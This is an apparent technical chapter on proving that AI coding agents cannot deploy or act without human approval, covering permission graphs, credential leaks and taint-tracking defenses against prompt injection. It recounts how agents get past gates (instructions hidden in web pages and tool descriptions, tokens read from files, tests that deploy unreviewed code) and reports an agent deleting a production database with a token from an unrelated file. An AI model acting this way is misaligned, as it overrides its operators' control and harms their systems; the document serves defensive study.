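An engineer can shrink a model by treating interchangeable versions as one or by checking parts of the pipeline separately. The result covers only the model sizes that the checker searched. Experience suggests, but does not prove, that most faults of this kind appear in small models, as the bookshop's did with two versions.

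A proof by induction avoids the limit. For the repaired deployer, the claim is that the approved set always includes the live version. This is true at the start. A write changes neither the approved set nor the live version, an approval only adds to the set, and a deployment installs only a version in the set. The claim therefore holds for any number of versions, agents and steps. In larger systems, the claim usually has to be more detailed for every action to preserve it, and finding such a claim is often the hard part.

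Some automatic methods also cover any number of participants. Finkbeiner and Seidl (2017), in *Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops*, checked workflows carried out by people, such as a system for reviewing conference papers. Using their tool, they found that two committee members could conspire to leak a secret. For one broad class of workflows, the tool can decide whether a given number of participants could conspire in this way, however many others take part. They also proved that no algorithm can decide this when the number of conspirators is unlimited.

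### Loops, retries and parallel branches

A reviewer may send a change back several times, which creates a loop. A model checker can handle a loop because it detects states it has already visited. But if the state includes a retry counter or a growing log, every pass through the loop creates a new state to check. *Pramana* dealt with this by limiting its audit log to six entries.

Retries also expose a gap in the stronger formula. Once the reviewer has approved x, "approved earlier" stays true. Suppose the deployment of x times out, the shop deploys z instead, and the deployer then retries x. Production goes back to an older version, and the formula still holds. The shop can close this gap by letting each approval authorize only one deployment.

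Crashes multiply the possible orders of events. *RECEIPT* (2026) modeled an agent that sends commands to running programs, where a program may exit between any two steps. Five of seven properties failed without the protocol's rules, and all seven held with them. Tests with real processes reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that approval gates in widely used agent frameworks can pause one branch of a run while a parallel branch continues and acts. If the reviewer then rejects the request, the action has already happened. A graph search would find this path if the graph shows the parallel branch as a separate route. Khan proposes a separate gate outside the framework, but its guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect goes through it.

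### Checking the path when a change commits

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, combine a graph check in advance with a second check at the moment of an irreversible action, such as merging code. A validator first confirms that every path in the plan has a suitable gate before the action. Plans may not contain loops, so a workflow with retries has to spell out each permitted attempt as a separate stretch of the plan. The reviewer's decision and the evidence for it then go into a ledger, a record to which the system can only add. A component called the commit adapter performs the action only if four conditions hold:

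1. **Path.** The steps that the run actually took match a path in the validated plan, and that path includes a completed gate of the required type.
2. **Policy.** The decision used the policy version and the ledger contents that the system fixed at the start.
3. **Content.** The artifact matches the digest, or cryptographic fingerprint, in the decision record. A later section explains this step.
4. **Reuse and automation.** If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it meets the policy's conditions for that. A reused approval also needs a new record in the ledger.

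The trusted base consists of the adapter, the plan validator, the service that writes to the ledger, and the transaction manager, which fixes the policy and the other inputs. An attacker who controls any of them can defeat the guarantee. The agent is outside the trusted base, and the language model never supplies the record of the path. An attacker who controls the agent can block a commit but cannot forge an approval. This holds only if the adapter alone has the credential for the action, which the design assumes but does not enforce.

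The validator made no wrong decisions when tested on 999 synthetic plans with 333 branching layouts. The faulty plans lacked a gate, had the wrong type of gate, or had gates on only some of their paths. Because the authors wrote the plans and chose the faults, they describe this as a unit test of the algorithm, not evidence that the design resists real attempts to bypass it.

They also converted 271,035 recorded human decisions from public data into their format. In the 252,386 cases where the data included the artifact, the replay reproduced its digest exactly. They then estimated what would happen if the system skipped some reviews, either by reusing decisions from matching cases or by combining reuse with automatic rules. Disagreement is the share of all decisions that would differ from the recorded human one.

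| Data | Decisions | Reuse only: skipped | Reuse only: disagreement | With rules: skipped | With rules: disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The overall rates look low partly because people still made most of the decisions. Among skipped reviews alone, disagreement with the rules in use was about 1% for code, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. One rule approved short translations that passed automatic checks. Disagreement was about 63% for the additional reviews it skipped. The ledger made it possible to trace these cases to that rule.

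A disagreement with the human decision may not be an error, because the human may have been wrong. The figures also do not measure how much harm a mistake would do. The public data contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the reuse figures show how often cases recur, not how often the full design would permit reuse. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their design with a deployed approval system or test the adapter's security. They note that a decision with a valid record can still be wrong.

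An automatic rule also changes what the graph check proves. The rule for code approves changes that affect only documentation and pass the other checks. It accounts for nearly all of the increase in skipped code reviews from 0.9% to 8.5%. The adapter accepts the rule's decisions as valid, even though no person has approved the changes. To prove that a person approved every change, an engineer must delete only the human gates from the graph and keep the automatic ones.

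## Permissions and credentials that can cause a deployment

The graph searches and models in the previous section took the arrows as given. In a running system, the arrows come from permissions and credentials, which change. An agent that had no way to deploy can gain one when an engineer shares a folder or one service passes a token to another. A proof about the approval gate must therefore cover the rights an agent could acquire as well as those it starts with.

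### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

An access matrix is a table of permissions with a row for each party and a column for each resource. An access control list stores one column of the table with the resource it protects. The bookshop's production server, for example, might keep a list that allows only the deployer to install artifacts. A capability system instead stores each row with the party it belongs to, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way.

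Both systems store the same table, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the table is only a snapshot and that the systems differ in how it can change. Many people had taken them to be equivalent because the table is the same.

In practice, access lists name user accounts rather than individual running programs, because someone has to keep the names up to date. If an engineer starts an agent from her own terminal, it runs under her account, and every access list treats it as her. If she is also a reviewer, the agent can approve its own changes. Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them, as the agent does here because of the account it runs under. In a capability system, by contrast, each running program is a separate party, so the engineer could start the agent with only a capability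 to write to one branch.

The systems also differ in how rights spread. In what Miller and colleagues call the object-capability model, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already holds capabilities to both of them. If no chain of references connects two groups of programs, no sequence of such transfers can connect them. Alice can also give Bob a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol until Alice switches it off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone Bob gave it to.

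The bookshop can't completely disconnect the agent from production, because approved changes have to get through, so it needs channels that carry data but not capabilities. Boebert argued in 1984 that capability systems could not enforce military secrecy rules, because one program could write a capability into shared memory and another could read it out. Miller and colleagues replied that such a transfer is possible only if the system cannot distinguish capabilities from data, and that nearly all capability systems can distinguish them.

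Boebert's objection applies to cloud API tokens because they are ordinary strings of characters. Any file, log or message that can contain text can therefore contain a token that permits deployment. If the deployer crashes and prints its settings, including its token, to the error log, the agent that monitors the log at night can read the token and use it to deploy.

### One readable token

If the bookshop puts the approval check and the deployer in one release service, the permission graph has six nodes: three parties (the agent, the reviewer and the release service), two stores (the branch and a folder of maintenance scripts) and production.

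| Party | Rights at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Read and write the branch, read the scripts folder |
| Reviewer | Read the branch, send approvals to the release service |
| Release service | Read the branch, deploy to production |

A single rule adds rights. Any party that can read a store acquires every right that a token in the store confers. To find out whether the agent can deploy, an engineer applies the rule until it adds no more rights, then looks for a deploy arrow from the agent to production. Initially, neither store contains a token, so the rule adds nothing and the agent has no such arrow.

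Another engineer now saves a script in the folder that restarts the website every night. The script includes a token from the hosting company. She needed a token only for restarts, but this one permits every operation on the production server. The new path has three steps:

1. The agent may read the scripts folder.
2. The folder contains the token, so the agent acquires the token's rights.
3. Those rights include deployment, so the graph gains an arrow from the agent to production.

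Nobody changed the agent's permissions, and the release service still rejects unapproved changes. Deleting the reviewer and the release service from the graph leaves this route intact, so the search from the previous section finds it, but only if someone has recorded that the folder contains a token. The rule also finds longer routes. If the token in the folder instead opened a password store that held the deploy token, applying the rule a second time would add the same arrow.

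### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies whether a party can ever acquire a particular right, given an access matrix and the commands that can change it. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, makes a fixed series of changes. These changes can add or delete rights, and create or destroy parties and resources. The bookshop's approval rule fits this form. If the reviewer has the right "approve" over a change, the rule gives the release service the right "deploy" over it.

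"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every access-matrix system, whether a given right can leak. The proof makes the access matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each party represents one cell of the tape, and its right over itself records the cell's symbol. Other rights link each cell to the next. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its symbols, and creating a party lengthens the tape. The system leaks the right exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could detect every leak could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

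Despite this result, people can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in programming language grammars, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can prove that a particular one is not. They also gave an algorithm for deciding safety when every command makes a single change, though they considered such systems unrealistic.

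The proof depends on creating parties without limit. If the bookshop's parties and resources are fixed, there are only finitely many possible matrices. The commands test only for rights that are present, so an engineer can ignore all deletions and keep adding rights until no command adds another. With three parties, six nodes and four kinds of right, this takes at most 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 additions. This method finds every leak, but it may also report some that a deletion would have prevented.

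But agents may start other agents, open new branches and request temporary credentials, so a fixed list of parties may not be realistic. The take-grant model allows unlimited creation and still has a fast algorithm. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in the same year as the undecidability result, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) addressed the same kind of question, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

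The model has four rules:

- **Take.** If x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant.** If x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create.** A party can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A party can give up rights it has over another node.

The scripts folder is an example of the take rule, where read access is the take right and the token is the folder's right over production. If every node is a party that can act, the agent can acquire the deploy right exactly when some party has it and a chain of take and grant arrows connects the agent to that party, whichever way each arrow points. The exact condition is more complicated when the graph includes stores, which can't act, but an algorithm can still check it in linear time.

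It may seem odd that the direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Suppose the release service may take rights from the agent, perhaps to run tests with the agent's credentials, but the agent has no rights over the release service. The deploy right can still leak:

1. The agent creates a store, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The release service takes the grant right over the store from the agent.
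3. The release service grants its deploy right to the store.
4. The agent takes the deploy right from the store.

The second and third steps need the release service's cooperation, which a correctly written service would never give. A "no" from the algorithm is strong evidence because it holds even if every party conspires, but a "yes" may mean only that the release service could give its right away if it were badly written or compromised. Snyder later studied theft, in which the parties that initially hold the right never grant it to anyone.

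The take-grant rules also cannot require approval before a right is transferred. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* criticizes analyses that consider only the arrangement of the access graph and ignore how the programs in it behave. The bookshop needs both an access graph in which only the release service can deploy and a proof that the service's code deploys only approved changes.

### The confused deputy

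A program can also misuse a permission without giving it to anyone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

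Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user and could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two, and some authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler a capability that identifies the output file and authorizes writing to it. A user without a capability to the billing file cannot pass one.

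The bookshop's rollback command has the same flaw. The agent has no permission to deploy, but it can name an old artifact, which the deployer then installs using the deployer's own permissions. Production's access list allows this because the request comes from the deployer. To prevent this, the release service should accept a request only if it includes an unforgeable approval of the named artifact. A later section explains how to bind the approval to the artifact.

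An agent might be able to deploy through any component that holds the deploy credential. Suppose the build service has a copy and runs the agent's automated tests before anyone has reviewed the branch. The agent writes those tests, so it can include one that reads the credential from the build service's settings and deploys the branch without going through the release service's approval check.

The shop should therefore give the credential only to the component that checks approvals, and that component should never run unreviewed code. The commit adapter in *Guarded Commits* depends on the same condition. Limiting the credential to one component also makes the proof smaller, because an engineer who finds three holders has to prove that all three check approvals.

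### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane writes that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

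The agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that he did not know it could also delete production data. A single call to Railway, the hosting company, deleted the production volume in nine seconds with no confirmation step. The volume also held its own backups, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, according to its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

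The permission graph for this incident is agent → file → token → production volume, with no person on the route. The bookshop's scripts folder creates a similar path. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that the agent had found the access, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The distinction may matter for blame, but the graph is the same either way because an agent that can read a token can use it.

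Crane also wrote that the project's rules told the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. Techzine concluded that such rules in prompts and configurations are not enforceable controls. Instructions to the model do not remove any arrows from the graph.

The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one environment of one project, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have blocked the path to production. However, the three token scopes he lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it permits, so a token for managing production domains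 might still have been able to delete the production volume.

After the incident, Railway changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. Its web dashboard already worked this way. The delay gives someone time to notice a mistake, but a deletion that nobody notices still goes through without approval.

### Proving what a policy permits

The central question in Crane's account is what the credential allowed, which he hadn't thought to ask. For some cloud systems, software can prove the answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls access through policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny requests. AWS's tool Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula about a request's sender, action, resource and circumstances, such as the network address it came from. The formula is true if at least one "allow" statement matches the request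 and no "deny" statement does.

Zelkova passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that tries to find values that make a formula true or prove that there are none. To check the bookshop's agent, an engineer would ask whether the policy formula is true for any request in which the sender is the agent, the action is "deploy" and the resource is production. If the solver finds one, the engineer gets an example of a request that would succeed. If it proves there is none, the policy blocks every request by the agent to deploy to production.

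A solver is useful here because policies often contain wildcards. Suppose the shop lets the agent perform any action on resources whose names begin with "shop-pr", intending to cover "shop-prices". The rule also matches "shop-production". A test that tried only the price files would pass, but the solver would return the production server as a counterexample.

The same method can compare two policies. If there is no request that the new policy allows and the old one does not, the new policy grants no new access. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service built on this kind of reasoning, lets customers run this comparison before a policy change takes effect. It also reports resources that someone outside a chosen group of accounts can reach. By 2022 Zelkova was handling about a billion solver queries a day, according to Neha Rungta of AWS.

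Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, is designed to make policies easier to analyze. It has no loops, and its designers chose features that allow each policy to be translated exactly into logic. Any counterexample a solver finds is therefore a real request that violates the property being checked, and a proof covers every request that fits the application's declared data types. AWS also used the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of the language, including that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it.

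These proofs cover what a credential permits but not who can read it. A perfect analysis of PocketOS's token would have shown that it could delete the volume, but not that the token was in a file the agent could open. A single query also does not follow a chain of permissions. The agent may have no right to deploy but be allowed to start a program that runs with the release service's rights, or to edit the policy itself. An engineer can use the solver to establish each permission, then search the graph of these permissions for chains. Permissions may still change after the check, which a later section discusses.

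### Cutting influence at each tool call

A permission graph drawn in advance covers everything an agent might do. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each tool call just before it runs, when its arguments and the origins of its data are known. *PACE* also proves that reviewing a tool beforehand can be insufficient. For example, two email tools may have identical code, while the written instructions of one lead the model to copy a password into the message. A review that examines only the code must give both tools the same verdict, so if one can leak in use, the review cannot soundly exempt either from checks at run time.

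PACE keeps a graph of where data came from and which calls it passed through. When the agent proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments and adds the call and its possible effect to the graph. It then makes two checks:

- **Path confinement** looks for routes from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and proposes a cut, made up of arrows rather than nodes.
- **Capability and effect verification** tests whether the user's authenticated request authorizes the call's effects. The request sets limits such as the resource, the arguments, the budget and an expiry time. Text that the model writes cannot widen these limits.

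Earlier calls have already happened, so the cut can include only arrows that belong to the current call. PACE must therefore either block the call or sever every argument that untrusted or protected data reaches. It usually blocks the call, because severing arguments is rarely safe: the model might not have proposed the call without the untrusted data.

Path confinement can block a useful call that capability verification accepts. Suppose a bookshop employee asks the agent to copy the carriers' new prices into the delivery rates, and the shop has classed rate changes as unsafe. Path confinement blocks the call because the prices come from outside web pages, while capability verification accepts it because the employee asked for exactly this update.

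Li and colleagues describe two configurations that resolve this differently. PACE-C, the certified configuration, keeps the cut and blocks the update. They prove that a chain of influence cannot complete in PACE-C if the graph represents every link, the labels are correct, and the system carries out the cut. PACE-P, the evaluated configuration, can restore a blocked call if the capability check accepts it, and the update then goes ahead. The proof of separation does not apply to a restored call because the path from the untrusted data remains intact. PACE-P can also apply predefined repairs to a call without checking the result again, and it can release some low-impact calls that fail the authorization or budget test.

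All the experiments used PACE-P and covered eight benchmarks and three families of language models. The attacks hid instructions in material such as web pages and tool descriptions. In 79 comparisons with other defenses, PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and had a higher rate in three. On the full benchmarks, it reduced performance on legitimate tasks by at most 2.92 percentage points compared with no defense. The remaining risk varied widely. In the worst group of attacks on OpenAI's model, the success rate fell from 100% to 8% on AgentDojo, but only from 50.5% to 31% on one version of InjecAgent.

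Li and colleagues also ran a search that adapted its attacks to the defense, using 30 goals outside the user's authority. The attacks achieved 21 of these goals without a defense and none with PACE-P. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate against PACE-P extends to 11.4%.

A separate test of the components, on 1,167 cases with one model, indicates how much each check contributed. On AgentDojo the results were:

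| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path confinement only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Capability and effect verification only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% |

Path confinement alone stopped the attacks largely by blocking legitimate work as well. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls and completed no legitimate tasks. Restoring blocked calls let full PACE-P complete 33.3% of these tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defense. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to the capability check, and they found no benchmark on which the full combination was safer than every simpler version. They did not test PACE-C, but these figures suggest that it would refuse much of what users ask for.

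In PACE, authority also comes from the user who gives the agent a task rather than from a reviewer, so an employee who asks for a deployment could authorize it without a reviewer. To enforce its rule, the bookshop would have to issue the deploy capability only when a reviewer approves a change.

The graph does not record a tool's hidden side effects, and it can miss a data flow when the model rewrites the data. If the agent reads "€3.20" on a carrier's page and writes "320 cents" in its next call, PACE may not link the two. The graph would then have no arrow between them for a cut to remove.

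## Taint tracking in agent runtimes and release workflows

PACE can lose track of data that a model rewrites. Taint tracking avoids having to recognize the data by giving a low integrity label to everything from an untrusted source and passing that label on to whatever a program computes from it, however different the result looks. A check at the sink then blocks anything with a low label.

### Explicit and implicit flows

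Suppose a script at the bookshop reads a delivery rate from the agent's branch, adds tax, and decides whether to run a promotion:

```
1  rate = read(agent_branch)
2  tax = 0.2
3  price = rate * (1 + tax)
4  promo = false
5  if rate > 5:
6      promo = true
7  publish(price, promo)
```

The agent's branch has a low label. The constants in the script have a high label because a reviewer approved the script. Line 1 therefore makes `rate` low. Line 3 combines `rate` with `tax`, which is high, so `price` is low too. This is an explicit flow because the agent's data goes into the result.

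Line 6 copies only the constant `true`, which is high, but it runs only because of the agent's rate. This is an implicit flow. To catch it, a tracker keeps a program-counter label, which is the integrity of the conditions that led to the current instruction. Line 5 tests a low value, so the program-counter label is low at line 6, and `promo` becomes low too. `publish` then rejects both values.

If the rate is 3, however, line 6 never runs. `promo` keeps its high label even though the agent's rate determined its value. A slightly different script makes the gap worse:

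```
promo = true
keep = true
if rate > 5:
    keep = false
if keep:
    promo = false
publish(promo)
```

| Step | Agent's rate is 6 | Agent's rate is 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two lines | Both variables true, high | Both variables true, high |
| `if rate > 5` | `keep` becomes false, low | Skipped; `keep` stays true, high |
| `if keep` | Skipped; `promo` stays true, high | `promo` becomes false, high |
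| `publish(promo)` | Publishes true | Publishes false |

The agent's rate alone decides whether the promotion runs, yet `promo` has a high label both times. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace this kind of example to Fenton's work in the 1970s, and they found the same flaw in a current agent system.

The flaw affects dynamic trackers, which assign labels while a program runs and so follow only the branch it takes. The usual fix is to stop the program before an instruction with a low program-counter label changes a high variable. With a rate of 6, the script would stop at `keep = false`. The agent could then control whether the script finishes, but not what it publishes.

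A static tracker examines both branches before the code runs. It finds that `keep` might change under a low condition, so it labels `keep` and then `promo` low for every run. It also raises false alarms, for instance about a branch that can never execute. Because it needs the code in advance, it suits release workflows, which are files in a repository, but not programs that an agent writes and runs mid-task.

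### What label a model's output gets

Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a prompt affected which words of a language model's answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore cautiously assigns the output the lowest integrity level of anything in the model's context. If the agent reads nine approved files and one web page, everything it writes afterwards has low integrity. This covers the "320 cents" case that PACE can miss, because the rule ignores the output's content. The paper also mentions a more permissive approach, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates it from those messages alone.

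The cautious rule can greatly limit what an agent can do. Labels can fall but never rise by themselves, so after enough reads everything is untrusted and the agent can do nothing important, a problem known as label creep. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which some of the data contains hidden instructions. A basic agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks with no checks, but 20.0% when it had to obey the labels, even though nobody was attacking it.

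### FIDES

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the agent's context trusted by hiding untrusted data from the model. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the contents have to be read, a second model with no access to tools reads them, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable, also marked untrusted. A policy can then require the choice of tool and the recipient of a message to be trusted, while allowing the message body to be untrusted.

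Some tasks depend on the hidden data, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no and record that restriction in the label, so that a policy can accept the answer despite its low integrity. This approach assumes that a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a malicious instruction, but at the bookshop such an answer can still decide whether production rolls back to last month's version.

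The formal guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues show that their tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows. Restated for integrity, the property compares two states, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in untrusted data. If the run from d₁ changes the data by some function g, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on all trusted variables. The definition applies the same g to both states, even if the program would have taken another path from d₂. The promotion script satisfies the property because it sets `promo` to a constant on either path. Costa and colleagues chose this property because they considered noninterference too restrictive for useful agents.

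On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without policy checks, and 21 against FIDES without them. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data mainly let the agent complete more work under them:

| Tasks completed without attacks (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
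| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues labeled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels already covered the attacks being tested. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, so the zero result is less impressive than it looks.

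Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework on May 20, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES checks labels before each sensitive tool runs and can turn a refusal into a request for human approval. However, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted, so one missing label could open a path that the checks would never examine. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. It also lists label creep as a limitation, meaning that after one untrusted read, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that content.

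### CaMeL and LLMbda

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, likewise separates a model that plans from a model that reads untrusted data. The planning model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. Garby and colleagues found the untaken-branch flaw in CaMeL, as well as a second leak. When the interpreter blocks a program, a retry loop outside the interpreter starts another attempt without tracking labels. Whether an attempt was blocked reveals one bit of information, so repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. Debenedetti and colleagues had not proved that CaMeL's tracking was sound, and they called formalization a crucial direction for further work.

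Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its taint tracking is sound. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Code that the model writes starts with the conversation's label as its program-counter label, so nothing the code computes can be more trusted than the conversation that produced it. The theorems cover every program in the language, including those a model generates at run time. They apply to the actual interpreter that calls the model, not a simplified description of it.

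The main theorem is a form of noninterference for probabilistic programs that may stop early. It compares two runs whose starting states differ only in untrusted data. Each trusted result has a probability in each run, and the larger of the two, summed over all trusted results, is at most 1.

For example, suppose that with one version of the agent's file, the bookshop's script sets the free-delivery threshold to €40 with probability 0.6. With another version, it sets €40 with probability 0.5 and €50 with probability 0.3. In both cases, it otherwise stops. The larger probability is 0.6 for €40 and 0.3 for €50. These add up to 0.9, so the theorem allows this behavior. If the second version instead set €50 with probability 0.5 and never set €40, the sum would be 1.1, which the theorem rules out.

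Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two distributions of results is at most the average probability that a run stops before finishing, here (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. If a program always finishes, the distributions must be identical. An engineer who relies on this theorem should therefore check what happens when a script stops early. If the deployer falls back to an old setting after every failure, an agent that can cause failures can choose when production uses that setting.

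Randori, an agent written to test the language, first practices its plan on an artificial copy of the world, where it can retry safely. It then runs the finished plan once on the real data, which avoids CaMeL's retry leak. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with tracking always on. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With only 16 different tasks, the difference between 36 and 32 is well within the margin of error.

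Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In about two-thirds of the 1,296 runs, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never have used, so the fairer figure is two of the remaining 423. Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Randori let the payment through because its planning model is allowed to add endorsements to the plan, which raise the label of untrusted data. Without endorsements, the attack failed, but some legitimate tasks failed too, and one model's score fell from 36 to 30 out of 48.

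Endorsement also limits what the theorem guarantees. Garby and colleagues prove that raising integrity labels cannot leak a secret, but they do not prove any limit on what the endorsed data can affect, which is the question at an approval gate. The full integrity guarantee holds only for plans with no endorsements.

### Recovering from label creep

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) examine what an agent can do after a low label blocks it. In their system, the label after a series of reads is the minimum of the starting label and the labels of everything read. Further reading can never raise this minimum, so the agent cannot clear the block by consulting better sources. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call blocked for low trust can proceed only if a trusted component transforms the data, assigns a suitable label to data that had none, or makes an exception for that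 call.

An exception covers one call with its exact arguments and leaves the agent's label unchanged, so the next call needs its own exception. A person, a fixed rule or another model may grant exceptions, within limits that the deployment sets beforehand.

APPA can also avoid the problem by sending a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted material. The copy starts with the original's label, and its label falls as it reads. It returns its findings in a format the original set in advance, such as a ticket number and one of four severity levels. APPA then discards the copy's conversation, so the original never sees the untrusted text. But the untrusted text can still mislead the copy into returning the wrong severity, and Kravchenko and colleagues leave it to each deployment to decide whether such answers should get a high label.

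In 6,600 test episodes on two benchmarks, no attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA guarded. With APPA, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. On the researchers' own benchmark of office workflows, one model completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies, and 35% without the suggested remedies for blocked calls. Attacks failed in all three cases, so these two recovery features account for the extra tasks completed.

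On the same benchmark, two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as who exactly may receive a document, so the comparison does not show how well FIDES could perform with better policies. The 1,320 episodes also repeat only 44 task designs, which makes them much weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

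### When the agent is the source

All these systems are designed to protect an agent from the data it reads. The agent starts with a trusted label and loses it when it reads something untrusted. If it has read only trusted data, its actions pass the integrity checks even when the model makes a mistake. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make harmful mistakes on trusted data too. *APPA* treats the model as untrusted but still allows any call whose label and history satisfy the policy.

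At the approval gate, the agent is the untrusted source, so everything it writes is labeled low-integrity from the start, even a correct fix based entirely on approved files. Label creep inside the agent no longer matters because the output has no high-integrity label to lose. An endorsement that the agent writes into its own plan cannot count, since the agent would be approving its own work.

An engineer could still use the same mechanism in LLMbda by giving the conversation a low label before the first prompt. All the code the model writes would then run with a low program-counter label. Any tool that requires trusted input would reject calls from that code, so the agent could write to its branch but not deploy.

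Most of the useful tracking then happens after the agent has finished. Suppose the bookshop's test service runs the agent's branch and saves compiled files to speed up later builds. After the reviewer approves the two changed lines, the build service combines the main branch, which is high, with the saved files, which are low because unreviewed code produced them. The resulting artifact is low, and the deployer should refuse it. If nobody tracks the saved files, the artifact looks as trustworthy as the main branch.

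Label creep is a problem here too, because one low-integrity file makes the whole artifact low-integrity. A team can build only from high-integrity inputs, or have a person approve the low-integrity ones, which raises their label.

### Taint in GitHub workflows

Many projects build and release software with GitHub Actions, which runs workflows after repository events such as a new issue or a merge. A workflow is a file that lists jobs and their steps, and a growing number of these steps run AI agents. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaintAWI, a static analyzer that looks for places where outsiders' text can influence these agents or the steps after them.

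TaintAWI first turns each workflow into a dependency graph. The nodes are values and steps, and the arrows show where data can go and which step can run next. It then needs three lists. The sources are texts that outsiders can write, such as issues, comments and branch names. The sinks are the prompts of agents that can act, along with later commands that change something. The guards are conditions that keep outsiders from starting the agent, such as a list of permitted users. Five rules spread the taint:

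1. Every source starts out tainted.
2. Taint follows the data arrows.
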